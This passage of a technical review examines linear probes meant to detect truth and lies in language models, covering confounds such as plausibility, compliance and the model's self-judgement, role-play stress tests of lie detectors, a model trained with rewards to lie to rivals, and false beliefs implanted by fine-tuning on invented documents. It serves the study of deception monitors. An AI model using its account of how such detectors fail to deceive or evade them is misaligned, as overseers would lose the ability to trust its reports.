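The pooled figure also hides large differences between types of foil. With the 503 rule-generated foils added, the probe's AUROC was .994 on negations but only .76 to .81 on foils that replace one thing with another. The average over the seven types was .900, compared with .968 for the pooled set, where reversed claims dominate.

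The model's own representations may also mix validity with plausibility. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that the directions for the two concepts are very similar, that steering along either one affects judgements of the other, and that models with more similar directions show more belief bias. The directions may be similar because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, so training data contains few valid but implausible arguments. If the directions overlap this much, subtracting a plausibility direction from a probe could remove some of the validity signal, a problem that balancing the test items avoids.

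### A task where the answer gives nothing away

Villuri and colleagues also built a task in which the candidate answer has no plausibility of its own. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The candidate answer states its final position, and the model has to classify it as correct or incorrect. Each false position is the true endpoint of another series with the same number of steps, so true and false answers use the same positions. A probe given only the candidate answer had an AUROC of .500.

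On series of four to six steps, the small model's logit margin had an AUROC of .538 and a probe had an AUROC of .581. On series of two or three steps, the margin reached .587 and the probe .704. The model answered YES every time on both. Villuri and colleagues interpret these results to mean that the model can't do the task on the longer series and can partly do it on the shorter ones. With 1,600 trials, the probe's .581 on the longer series is probably a real effect, but it corresponds to a d' of only 0.29.

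The .704 on short series can't come from the plausibility of the answer, so it is unusually clean evidence that a probe detects a relation between the question and the answer. That relation could still be something simpler than correctness. If most of the moves go left and the stated position is far to the right, the answer can be ruled out without working out the endpoint. Foils one unit away from the correct position would test whether the model had computed it.

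### Answers that models write themselves

In the logic and maze tasks, the experimenter chooses the candidate answers. Many studies of truth probes instead let a model write an answer and train a probe to predict whether it is correct, so the experimenter no longer controls how right and wrong answers look. This lack of control allowed ten visible features of the text to outperform the probe when Villuri and colleagues tried this with the 4B model. The features still did better under a more lenient definition of a correct conclusion, with an AUROC of .970 against the probe's .837, and adding the probe to them did not improve the result.

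The labels caused a further problem. Villuri and colleagues first labelled answers by checking for keywords, then had two leading language models judge them, which cut the share counted as strictly correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. With the keyword labels, the probe (.856) seemed to do nearly as well as the text features (.870). But keyword overlap is a property of the text, so any activation that reflects the wording will predict it. This false signal also carried over to new argument structures, even though researchers often rely on testing with new structures to rule out such artefacts.

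Reading the activations before the model starts to write doesn't avoid the confound either. At that point, four measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on new structures better than any probe did. A probe used at that point may detect that a problem is hard without detecting anything about the answer. These results don't rule out a correctness signal in the activations, but a probe's AUROC on written answers is poor evidence of one unless it beats baselines like these difficulty measures.

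### Wrong answers with strong associations

We can sort a model's factual errors by how much they depend on what the model has learned about the subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". That association gives the right answer to where he studied but a wrong one to where he was born. A model has no such association for an obscure person and may name a random city.

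Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was greater than the average for correct answers. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Detection methods separated correct answers from unassociated errors with AUROCs of about .86 to .93, but they separated correct answers from associated errors with AUROCs of only .48 to .69.

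Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether the result is true. In their data, associated errors make up 16% of all errors, so a detector with an AUROC of .69 on associated errors and .93 on unassociated errors would have a pooled AUROC of .89, which hides its weakness on associated errors. The associated share is higher for well-known subjects, the ones people are likely to ask about. Among the most popular subjects, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, compared with 1% and 94% among the least popular.

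This comparison is slightly harder for the detectors than true matching would be. Every associated error depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, and many correct answers depend on it less than that average. A score that measured only this dependence would therefore rank associated errors above correct answers and have an AUROC below .5. An AUROC of .69 suggests that at least one method detects something besides this dependence. It would be fairer to compare associated errors only with correct answers that depend on the subject equally.

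### Statements about things that don't exist

An experimenter can also write statements whose truth no model could have learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, did this with invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They wrote 6,252 such statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, along with about 16,400 true and false ones about real things. They tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

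If a probe's score measured how strongly a model's knowledge supports a statement, invented statements should score near the middle. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three kinds of two-way probe on true and false statements, then added conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to decide when a score is clear enough to label a statement "true" or "false". All other statements counted as "neither". Even so, the probes often classified invented statements confidently as true or false.

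This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such a probe on arbitrary text, but the probe may still separate true statements from false ones. Its training data included no invented names, so training didn't determine where they would fall along the probe's direction. Their position doesn't affect the AUROC for known truths and falsehoods.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a three-way probe as a remedy. Three linear classifiers each separate one class (true, false or neither) from the other two, and the probe converts their scores into three probabilities. It also reads every token of a statement instead of only the last. It classified statements much better than the two-way probes and worked better on new topics. A simpler three-way classifier that read only the last token did about as well on the topic it was trained on, so much of the improvement there probably comes from having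 examples of the third class.

They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are far from exact opposites, which they take as evidence that models don't represent truth along a single axis. Invented names complicate this conclusion because they are unfamiliar strings of letters, so a classifier could recognise "neither" by detecting an unknown name. That would also tilt the other two directions, since both classifiers have to reject the invented statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation. Real but obscure cities would be a useful comparison, because the model would not know their countries either.

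### How well does likelihood measure plausibility?

To match true and false statements on plausibility, researchers often measure it by the likelihood a language model assigns to each statement. This works fairly well for simple events. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, compared pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. In pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", where the reversed event is usually impossible, five models gave the plausible sentence a higher likelihood 93% to 98% of the time. When the reversed event was only unlikely, as with a boy tutoring a nanny, they gave the more plausible sentence a higher likelihood in 74% to 84% of pairs. People rated that sentence as more plausible in 95% of these pairs.

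In these pairs the possible event is also the typical one, so they don't show whether likelihood tracks possibility or typicality. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by varying the last word of sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor." The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave the possible sentence a higher likelihood than the impossible one, with an example of each type of word.

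| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Possible sentence more likely |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical) | stamp (unrelated) | 100% |
| doctor (typical) | medication (related) | 98% |
| patient (unusual, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 97% |
| patient (unusual, related) | medication (related) | 79% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 79% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (related) | 31% |

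In the last row, the impossible sentence usually gets the higher likelihood because its final word fits the topic. All the models did worse than chance on this comparison in English, with scores from 17% to 43%. Larger models did no better, and more training didn't help in a family of models that Michaelov and colleagues followed through training. Each comparison had only 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin, but the English result is too far below 50% to be chance, and the Mandarin result was similar.

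The averages in *Shades of Zero* (2025) look more reassuring. In every model tested, average surprisal, the negative logarithm of likelihood, rose steadily from probable events to improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones. This is compatible with the finding of Michaelov and colleagues, because averages can differ even when many individual pairs are reversed, and because Michaelov and colleagues deliberately chose words that would mislead a model.

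Two statements with equal likelihood can differ in whether they describe something possible, and a probe might detect that difference. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), directions in a model's activations separated categories such as improbable and impossible better than its output probabilities did. If an experimenter matches true and false statements on likelihood but some of the false ones describe impossible events, a probe could reject those without containing any information about the particular facts.

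### The limits of matching

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) applied likelihood matching to factual statements. They objected that a widely used collection of true and false statements contains falsehoods that are too obvious, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." For each true statement, they listed every alternative ending in the data and computed the perplexity of each version, which is low when a model assigns the text a high probability. They then drew false statements with probabilities that depended on perplexity, to get falsehoods that are plausible under the model. Earlier findings held up only partly on these more realistic data sets, and probes had trouble with statements that the models had generated themselves.

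Matching on likelihood can also make it harder to test what a model has learned. A model tends to give a high likelihood to facts it has learned, so if an experimenter keeps only truths that are no likelier than falsehoods, many of them will be facts the model hasn't learned. A low AUROC could then reflect that missing knowledge. Servedio and colleagues therefore kept a fact only if its true version ranked among the likeliest alternatives. But selecting truths for high likelihood can bring back the correlation between truth and likelihood that matching was meant to remove. Reporting the AUROC of likelihood alone on the final test set would show how much of that correlation remains.

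Matching statements on a good measure of plausibility can still leave substantial confounding. Suppose that plausibility is normally distributed within each class with a standard deviation of 1, and that truths are on average 2 units more plausible than falsehoods. A score that perfectly tracked only plausibility would have an AUROC of .92. If we compared only statements with the same value on a measure that correlates at .89 with plausibility within each class, truths would still be 0.4 units more plausible on average, because a falsehood needs a larger upward error to reach the same measured value. The standard deviation of plausibility within each class would also fall to 0.45 units. The score would therefore have a d' of 0.89 and an AUROC of .74 on these statements, even though it contains no information about truth beyond plausibility.

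Matching can only balance properties that someone has thought to measure. The results above suggest several besides likelihood: whether the event is possible, how closely the words relate to each other, how familiar the names are, whether the sentence contains a negation and, for written answers, whether the sentence is complete. Matching on each additional property leaves fewer statements. In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 true statements and 10 of the 100 false ones are plausible. One-to-one matching on plausibility alone keeps 10 plausible pairs and 10 implausible pairs, or 40 of the 200 statements. An AUROC of .80 averaged over the two plausibility levels would then have a standard error of about .07.

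The remaining statements also include an unusually high proportion of surprising truths and believable falsehoods. The tightest controls in this literature use grid positions and rearranged sentences, and a probe that works on those may not work on ordinary facts. Experimenters can avoid some of these difficulties by reversing the relationship between truth and likelihood instead of removing it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* does this with prompts that make false answers more likely than true ones.

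## Experiments that set truth against likelihood, role and self-judgement

Imperfect matching usually leaves a plausibility-only probe with an AUROC above .50, which looks like evidence of a truth signal. In a conflict set, by contrast, every true item has the lower value of the rival variable, so a probe that follows the rival has an AUROC below .50, which no choice of threshold can produce. The test works even with a rough conflict set. The plausibility-only probe described earlier still had an AUROC of .16 when a tenth of the statements in each class broke the pattern.

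When truth and the rival are exact opposites on every test item, the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1, as Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. So an AUROC of .07 for truth is also an AUROC of .93 for the rival.

A high AUROC on a conflict set can mislead, because a probe can achieve it by tracking the rival property in reverse. For example, a probe that scores unlikely text higher would rank true statements first whenever they were the unlikely ones, even if it held no information about truth. Testing the same probe where truth and the rival property agree, or against several different rivals, guards against this.

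### Playing a flat-earther

Role-play easily sets truth against likelihood, role and instructions. When a model plays a flat-earther, for example, the false answer is likely, fits the role and follows the prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues used role-play to test eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. With the help of an AI agent, they wrote system prompts for 15 personas, including a conspiracy theorist, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They also collected 1,486 yes-or-no questions on which a persona's beliefs contradict the facts. Each of three models answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once in the persona, for a total of 8,916 responses.

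When each answer follows the prompt that produced it, most of the probes seem to work, but the prompt alone predicts perfectly whether an answer is true. The true answer is also the more likely one in 83% of pairs. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the persona's prompt. The prompt no longer distinguishes the true answer from the false one, and the persona's false answer is the one the model would naturally give.

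They also built three smaller data sets, each of which reverses one variable:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees 16 rounds of a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer, with mostly wrong answers filled in. In the next round it has to say, for example, whether 11 is a prime number. The false answers have a probability close to 1, and the true ones about .01.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 times 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with this view.
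- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Other prompts require round brackets, so the shape of the bracket doesn't reveal which answer is true.

The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, with each probe identified by its training data. In every column, a value above .5 means the probe tends to rank true answers higher.

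| Training data | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona's prompt | Against likelihood | Against persona belief | Against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual statements | .628 | .607 | .982 | .621 | .070 |
| Factual statements in chat format | .899 | .885 | 1.000 | .791 | .105 |
| Characters with a motive to deceive or be honest | .941 | .819 | .720 | .640 | .393 |
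| Replies to "Did you lie?" | .901 | .328 | 1.000 | .993 | .141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | .906 | .901 | .639 | 1.000 | .032 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | .196 | .655 | .643 | .000 | .956 |
| Factual statements plus forced-opposite questions (new probe) | .980 | .976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on plain factual statements is close to the ones Marks and Tegmark built. It scored .982 when truth was set against likelihood, which supports their view that such probes detect more than probable text. It scored .070 when truth was set against compliance, a d' near −2.1. This low score could mean that obedience outweighs a truth signal or that there is no truth signal, but the likelihood result makes the first explanation more plausible. If truth separated the compliance items as well as it separated the likelihood items, with a d' of about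 3.0, the weight on compliance in the additive model would have to be about 2.5. This is only a rough illustration because the two tests use different items and prompts.

The probe built from answers to "Are you being deceptive?" shows why a single conflict set isn't enough. It scored .956 when truth was set against compliance, the best result of any earlier probe on that test, but it ranked every answer that agreed with the persona's false belief above every true one. It also did badly when each answer followed its own prompt, so the .956 probably comes from a tendency to score disobedient answers higher.

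The "Did you lie?" probe, from *Did you lie?*, dropped from .901 to .328 under the persona's prompt. It may have dropped because the model wouldn't have written half of the answers in that context. Von Klinski and colleagues checked this by placing both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where half of them are also out of place, and the probe reached .991. Unfamiliar text alone therefore doesn't explain the drop, which depends on which answer the prompt favours.

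However, the compliance test does not reliably predict how a probe handles role-play. The probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the prompt had an AUROC of .032 on the compliance test but .901 under the persona's prompt. Obeying a rule about brackets and staying in character are both ways of following instructions, but they may affect the activations differently.

The confounds also depend on the model. The training data that gave .032 on Llama gave .989 on Gemma 3 27B and .355 on Gemma 4 31B. If one kind of training data avoids a confound in one model, a researcher therefore has to repeat the test on each new model.

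### Retraining on forced-opposite questions

Von Klinski and colleagues next trained a probe on true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, along with negated versions. They added forced-opposite questions, in which following the instructions means answering falsely. In one, the system prompt instructs the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both answers and label "Yes" as true, although the model assigns "No" a probability of more than 99%.

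The new probe had an AUROC of .976 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. Moving the original probe from the last token of the statement to the marker that ends the model's turn raised this AUROC from .607 to .898, but the AUROC against compliance was still only .164. Putting the statements in chat format changed little. Adding the forced-opposite questions raised the AUROC against compliance from .105 to 1.000 and the AUROC under the persona's prompt from .885 to .976. The original probe's low AUROC against compliance was therefore due to its training data, though much of its difficulty with role-play came from the token it read.

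The perfect scores on the three conflict sets are less impressive than they look because von Klinski and colleagues, as they acknowledge, designed the training data to remove those confounds. The results under the persona's prompt are better evidence, since the training data contained no personas, but they vary. On Llama, the lowest scores were .892 for a British wizard and .894 for a citizen of the *Star Trek* Federation. On Gemma 3, the wizard's score was .693. All these figures are averages of AUROCs computed within each persona, so they don't show whether one threshold would work for all 15.

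Von Klinski and colleagues also warn that they studied only single-turn conversations and models of up to 70 billion parameters, and that other confounds probably remain. A result on Gemma 4 supports the last warning. The "Did you lie?" probe had AUROCs of at least .990 on all three conflict sets but only .171 under the persona's prompt, so the drop must come from some variable that none of the three sets reverses.

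Jayabahu used a simple game to show why such retraining can work. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. In conversations with an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could track either one.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave false answers to every rival in the test. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies then had an average AUROC of .006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations. A probe's score can therefore be almost perfectly reversed even when another linear probe can recover the truth completely from the same activations.

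Reversal doesn't always happen when the labels coincide. In two other models, which gave all rivals the same answer whatever the bit, the ally-only probes had AUROCs of .815 and .969. The game is also a limited model of factual knowledge because the prompt states the bit, so a probe might just detect a copy of it. In addition, the probe fitted on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only probe.

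Another experiment by Jayabahu supports the earlier advice to keep a probe fixed when comparing conditions. Across 14 versions of the system prompt, newly fitted probes had AUROCs from .080 to 1.000, while one frozen probe stayed between .875 and 1.000. Someone who refitted the probe each time might have concluded that some prompts reverse the model's representation of truth.

### Truth and the model's belief

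A probe could pass every test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by tracking what the model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to each question from the ordinary assistant and discarded the question if those answers didn't agree with the facts. The assistant's usual answer is therefore true on every remaining question, so we can't tell from any score whether a probe tracks the truth or that answer.

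This suits their purpose, which is to detect lies. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise, and they define a model's belief as what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. A detector that tracks this belief should not flag honest mistakes. Someone who wants to check facts needs a different tool, because a probe that tracks belief will classify as true the errors that the model can't detect by itself.

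Belief is also harder to establish than truth. *Did you lie?* cautions that different beliefs can lead to the same behaviour, so a model's answers may not settle what it believes. Probes may not settle it either, since Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) concede in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that theirs may track coherence or likelihood. A practical substitute is to record whether a model judges its own answer to be correct. Because that judgement can be wrong, experiments can use cases where it conflicts with the truth.

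### Answers that a model misjudges

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) built a conflict set from such mistakes. Four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about which actor played a given character in a film. Lu sampled eight answers to each question, kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers, and picked one of each. In a separate turn, Lu asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the probability of "Yes" was at least .7 or at most .3 for both answers.

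| | Model endorses its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A: endorsed truth | B: rejected truth |
| Answer is wrong | C: endorsed error | D: rejected error |

The conflict set contains true answers that the model rejects and false answers that it endorses. A probe that follows correctness should score the true answers higher, while a probe that follows the model's judgement should score the false ones higher. The activations come from the last token of the answer, before the model is asked about its belief.

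If A, B, C and D stand for the average activations in the four cells, Lu defines one direction for judgement and one for correctness:

J = [(A − B) + (C − D)]/2

T = [(A − C) + (B − D)]/2

J is the average effect of endorsement, with right and wrong answers weighted equally, and T is the average effect of correctness, with endorsed and rejected answers weighted equally. Their sum is A − D, the difference between right answers the model endorses and wrong answers it rejects. If the model usually judges its own answers correctly, comparing right with wrong answers gives roughly this difference.

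J − T equals C − B, the vector from rejected truths to endorsed errors. Its dot product with A − D is |J|² − |T|². A probe built from the aligned cells therefore scores endorsed errors higher on average than rejected truths whenever J is longer than T, however well it separates the aligned cells.

Lu fitted J and T on one subject and tested them on conflict cases from the other, averaging over the middle and later layers. The table gives J's AUROC for predicting the model's judgement and T's AUROC for predicting correctness, with 95% intervals.

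| Model | Fitted on → tested on | J, for judgement | T, for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths → films | .750 (.715–.782) | .300 (.263–.339) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films → maths | .670 (.629–.708) | .368 (.332–.414) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | maths → films | .823 (.796–.848) | .222 (.191–.252) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films → maths | .572 (.540–.603) | .434 (.400–.471) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | maths → films | .708 (.679–.736) | .286 (.259–.321) |
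| Qwen2.5-14B | films → maths | .781 (.753–.802) | .215 (.196–.246) |
| OLMo-3-7B | maths → films | .928 (.899–.950) | .167 (.119–.243) |
| OLMo-3-7B | films → maths | .776 (.726–.821) | .441 (.379–.511) |

J still tracked the model's judgement in all eight transfers. T, the direction meant to capture correctness, ranked the conflict cases backwards in all eight, and only the last interval includes .5. Correctness and judgement are opposite labels in these cases, so an AUROC of .215 for correctness is also an AUROC of .785 for judgement. In that test, T predicted the model's judgement as well as J did.

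Lu also fitted the more usual difference of means between right and wrong answers, without using the judgements. This did no better, ranking endorsed errors above rejected truths in all eight transfers, with AUROCs for that ordering from .567 to .874. Even on new questions from the subject it was fitted on, T had an AUROC above .5 for correctness in only one of eight cases, Llama-3.1-8B on maths (.693).

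T follows judgement even though it gives endorsed and rejected answers equal weight. Projecting C − B onto T gives J·T − |T|², which is positive only if T overlaps strongly enough with J. Imperfect matching could cause this overlap. "Endorsed" covers every answer with a probability of "Yes" from .7 to 1, and within that group the right answers may still have higher probabilities than the wrong ones. Balancing a two-valued judgement would leave that difference in T, just as matching statements on a rough measure of plausibility leaves some difference in plausibility.

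### Likelihood, length and what remains of correctness

The likelihood of an answer doesn't explain Lu's results. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens alone had AUROCs for correctness from .232 to .692 on the conflict cases, so it favoured the truths in some tests and the errors in others. Lu removed the linear effects of log-probability and length from the probe scores and recomputed the gap between J's AUROC for judgement and T's AUROC for correctness. The gap remained positive in all eight transfers, ranging from .180 to .751. When Lu instead matched the conflict cases on length, the smallest gap was .198, with an interval from .065 to .329.

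The pattern also appeared on two public tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA, where Lu inserted each answer option in turn and fitted no new directions. Across 16 transfers, J predicted the model's judgement with AUROCs from .544 to .823, while T's AUROC for correctness was always below .5. J might have reflected a readiness to say "Yes", so Lu repeated the judgements with the letters X and Y and swapped their meanings halfway. The gap was still positive every time, although four of the intervals included zero because two conflict sets had only 4 and 13 rejected truths.

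The scores still contain some information about correctness. Lu also ran a regression on all four kinds of answer, comparing answers to the same question. In every transfer, the score from T rose with both correctness and judgement, but more with judgement (coefficients of .35 to .69) than with correctness (.10 to .23). In the additive model, with judgement in place of plausibility, this means δ is above zero but smaller than 2β, which the AUROC on the conflict set alone couldn't have shown.

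The choice of questions makes this a hard test. A model that gives both right and wrong answers to a question probably doesn't know the answer well, and when it confidently rejects a right answer, its activations may contain little further evidence that the answer is right. Lu's figures describe such cases but don't show how often they occur in ordinary use. The method also uses only differences between average activations, so a more flexible probe might find a stronger correctness signal.

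A model's threshold for endorsing an answer also affects which cases are in the conflict set. In the maths data, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 93% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones, which gives a d' of 0.80 and a c of −1.06. Qwen2.5-14B endorsed 45% and 11%, for a d' of 1.12 and a c of about +0.7. The smaller model's conflict cases are therefore mostly wrong answers it endorsed (1,719 of 1,887), and the larger model's are mostly right answers it rejected (1,314 of 1,563). The rejected right answers also differ between the two sets, because a model with a lenient threshold rejects only those it rates especially low, while one with a strict threshold also rejects many it rates as only slightly doubtful.

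*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports a related effect. Tran fitted a probe to the correctness of Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, froze the probe, and then asked the model the same questions again. When the model gave a wrong answer both times, the probe score rose on 79 of 80 questions. The score also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it, so a rise doesn't indicate that an answer has become true. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern once Tran had cleaned up its answers, but four other models didn't show it on questions the probe hadn't seen.

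Lu's results are compatible with the near-perfect scores of the retrained probe. A probe that followed the model's own judgement would do well on the role-play questions, where that judgement is correct, and badly on Lu's conflict cases, where it is wrong. But the two experiments also differ in their models, training data and way of obtaining answers, any of which might matter. Running the retrained probe on rejected truths and endorsed errors would test this explanation.

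### Changing the belief and leaving the truth alone

Lu recorded the models' judgements without changing them. Experimenters can also train a model to treat a false claim as true, then test whether a probe also scores it as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (2025) with 24 false claims of varying plausibility. Some concerned recent events, some were technical errors that sound reasonable, and some were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that presented it as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

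They then fitted a standard truth probe to the edited model, using true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They counted an implanted claim as successful only if the probe labelled the false claim true and the corresponding fact false. A misplaced threshold can't cause this reversal. The probe reversed the labels in most cases, and the main exceptions were the most absurd claims. The facts hadn't changed, so on the reversed items the probe followed what the model had learned.

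Even so, the probe may not measure a settled belief. Slocum and colleagues also tried to implant the claims using only a persuasive system prompt, and the probe's classification reversed for most of those too. Yet the prompted models often abandoned the claims when another model argued with them, while the fine-tuned models usually held on. The probe was therefore detecting something that a prompt can change temporarily. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adds that researchers can't assume that fine-tuning has produced a real belief either. The model might only be acting as if it believed the claims, and checking this requires the same kinds of evidence as for any other belief.

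Slocum and colleagues then looked for any direction that could still expose the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 topics they had left alone, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics to classify the remaining one. These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed every false claim about events after the end of the model's original training data and three of the five about earlier events.

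The successful detections could mean that the model retains a trace of the truth, or that the probe responds to the style of the training documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The implanted true claims help rule out the possibility that the probe only detects synthetic text, but Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief.

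Plausibility affected which claims they could implant. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the probability the model gave the false option in multiple-choice questions about each claim. That probability predicted how well implantation worked, with an r² near .6 on most measures. The model's rating of the claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted it only weakly.

This bears on the hardest ambiguity in the additive model: whether a score that rises with plausibility reflects a separate feature or the language model's estimate of truth. If models more readily come to believe claims to which they already assign high likelihood, even a probe that tracks belief perfectly will produce scores that correlate with likelihood. Removing everything in the score that correlates with likelihood would then also remove part of the belief signal.

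## Applying a trained probe to new data

Researchers usually fit a truth probe to simple statements and then want to use it on new topics, negated sentences or a model's replies in a conversation. Its accuracy often drops on this new data. The probe may no longer rank true items above false ones, or it may rank them as well as before but with all its scores shifted to one side of the threshold. Researchers can correct the threshold with a few labelled items, but they need a new probe if the ranking is lost.

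### Why accuracy can't show what went wrong

A probe with a d' of 2 and its threshold midway between the two class means is 84% accurate on balanced data. If we freeze the probe and apply it to a new data set, every score might rise by 2 standard deviations, or d' might fall to 0.4.

| | Every score rises by 2 | d' falls to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the old threshold | 58% | 58% |
| Hit rate | .999 | .58 |
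| False-alarm rate | .84 | .42 |
| AUROC | .92 | .61 |
| Accuracy with a new threshold | 84% | 58% |

Accuracy alone does not show whether a probe has lost sensitivity on new data or become biased. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA, a public test of truthful answering, and it classified 82.3% of held-out TruthfulQA items correctly. On eight other data sets its average accuracy was 54.4%, lower than the 63.3% they got by asking the model whether each answer was correct. From these accuracies, they inferred that the probe's direction contains no information about truth outside TruthfulQA.

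That may be right, but the classification rule used a fixed threshold of zero. An accuracy of 54.4% is consistent with either an AUROC of .56 and a well-placed threshold, or an unchanged d' of about 1.85 and a threshold 2.3 standard deviations from the midpoint. Training on more than 40 data sets raised accuracy to about 70% on kinds of task not in the training data, and about ten examples from each set were enough. The extra variety could have improved the direction, the threshold or both.

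*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trains probes on medical questions written in textbook style and applies them to three other styles of writing. The AUROC falls by .095 on average. The paper separately tests whether the scores still work as probabilities.

### Negated statements

Accuracy is more informative when it falls well below 50% on a balanced test set. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network that reads a model's activations. They trained it on LLaMA-30B's activations for statements about six topics, then tested it on scientific facts. Depending on the layer, it correctly classified 81% to 83% of these facts, but only 37% to 41% of negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

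In the equal-width model, a misplaced threshold alone can't push accuracy on balanced data below 50%. An accuracy of 37% implies a d' of −0.65 or lower and an AUROC of at most .32, which means the probe tended to score false negated statements above true ones.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the plain versions of the test facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training sets. The reversal supports this conclusion, but the later accuracies are ambiguous again, because a misplaced threshold could also produce them.

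Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a geometric explanation. In their account, truth moves a model's activations along a general direction G, which is the same for all statements, and along a polarity-sensitive direction P, which reverses when the statement contains a negation. True and false plain statements therefore separate along G + P, and negated ones along G − P. A probe fitted only to plain statements points along G + P, and its separation of negated statements is proportional to

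(G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|².

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum of two directions: G, which separates true from false in all statements, and P, which reverses for negated ones. The probe ranks negated statements backwards whenever P is longer than G. Training on both kinds of statement makes it possible to find G alone. Bürger and colleagues' classifier correctly classified 95% of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's own lies and truthful answers, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Accuracy depends on both direction and threshold, so the logistic probe might have had a poor direction or only a poor threshold.

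Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between G and P changes as Llama-3.1-8B processes a statement. At layer 7, P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and G about 9%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers G explained more than P. Transfer changed along with this balance. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, but in the middle layers it ranked them well. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe one stage of processing, the one Bürger and colleagues examined.

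This also bears on Bao and colleagues' conclusion that weaker models don't represent truth consistently, and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes. Bao and colleagues ran the same test on eight Llama models and six topics, and counted a transfer as successful if the AUROC exceeded .5, a lenient threshold. Probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where G and P are about equally strong and the formula predicts that transfer could succeed or fail. A later layer might have given better results for the same model.

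### Harder statements and questions

If AUROC falls on the new data, the threshold can't be the only cause of the probe's worse performance. The activations may lack information about truth, or they may encode it along a different direction. Training a second probe on the new data helps distinguish these cases.

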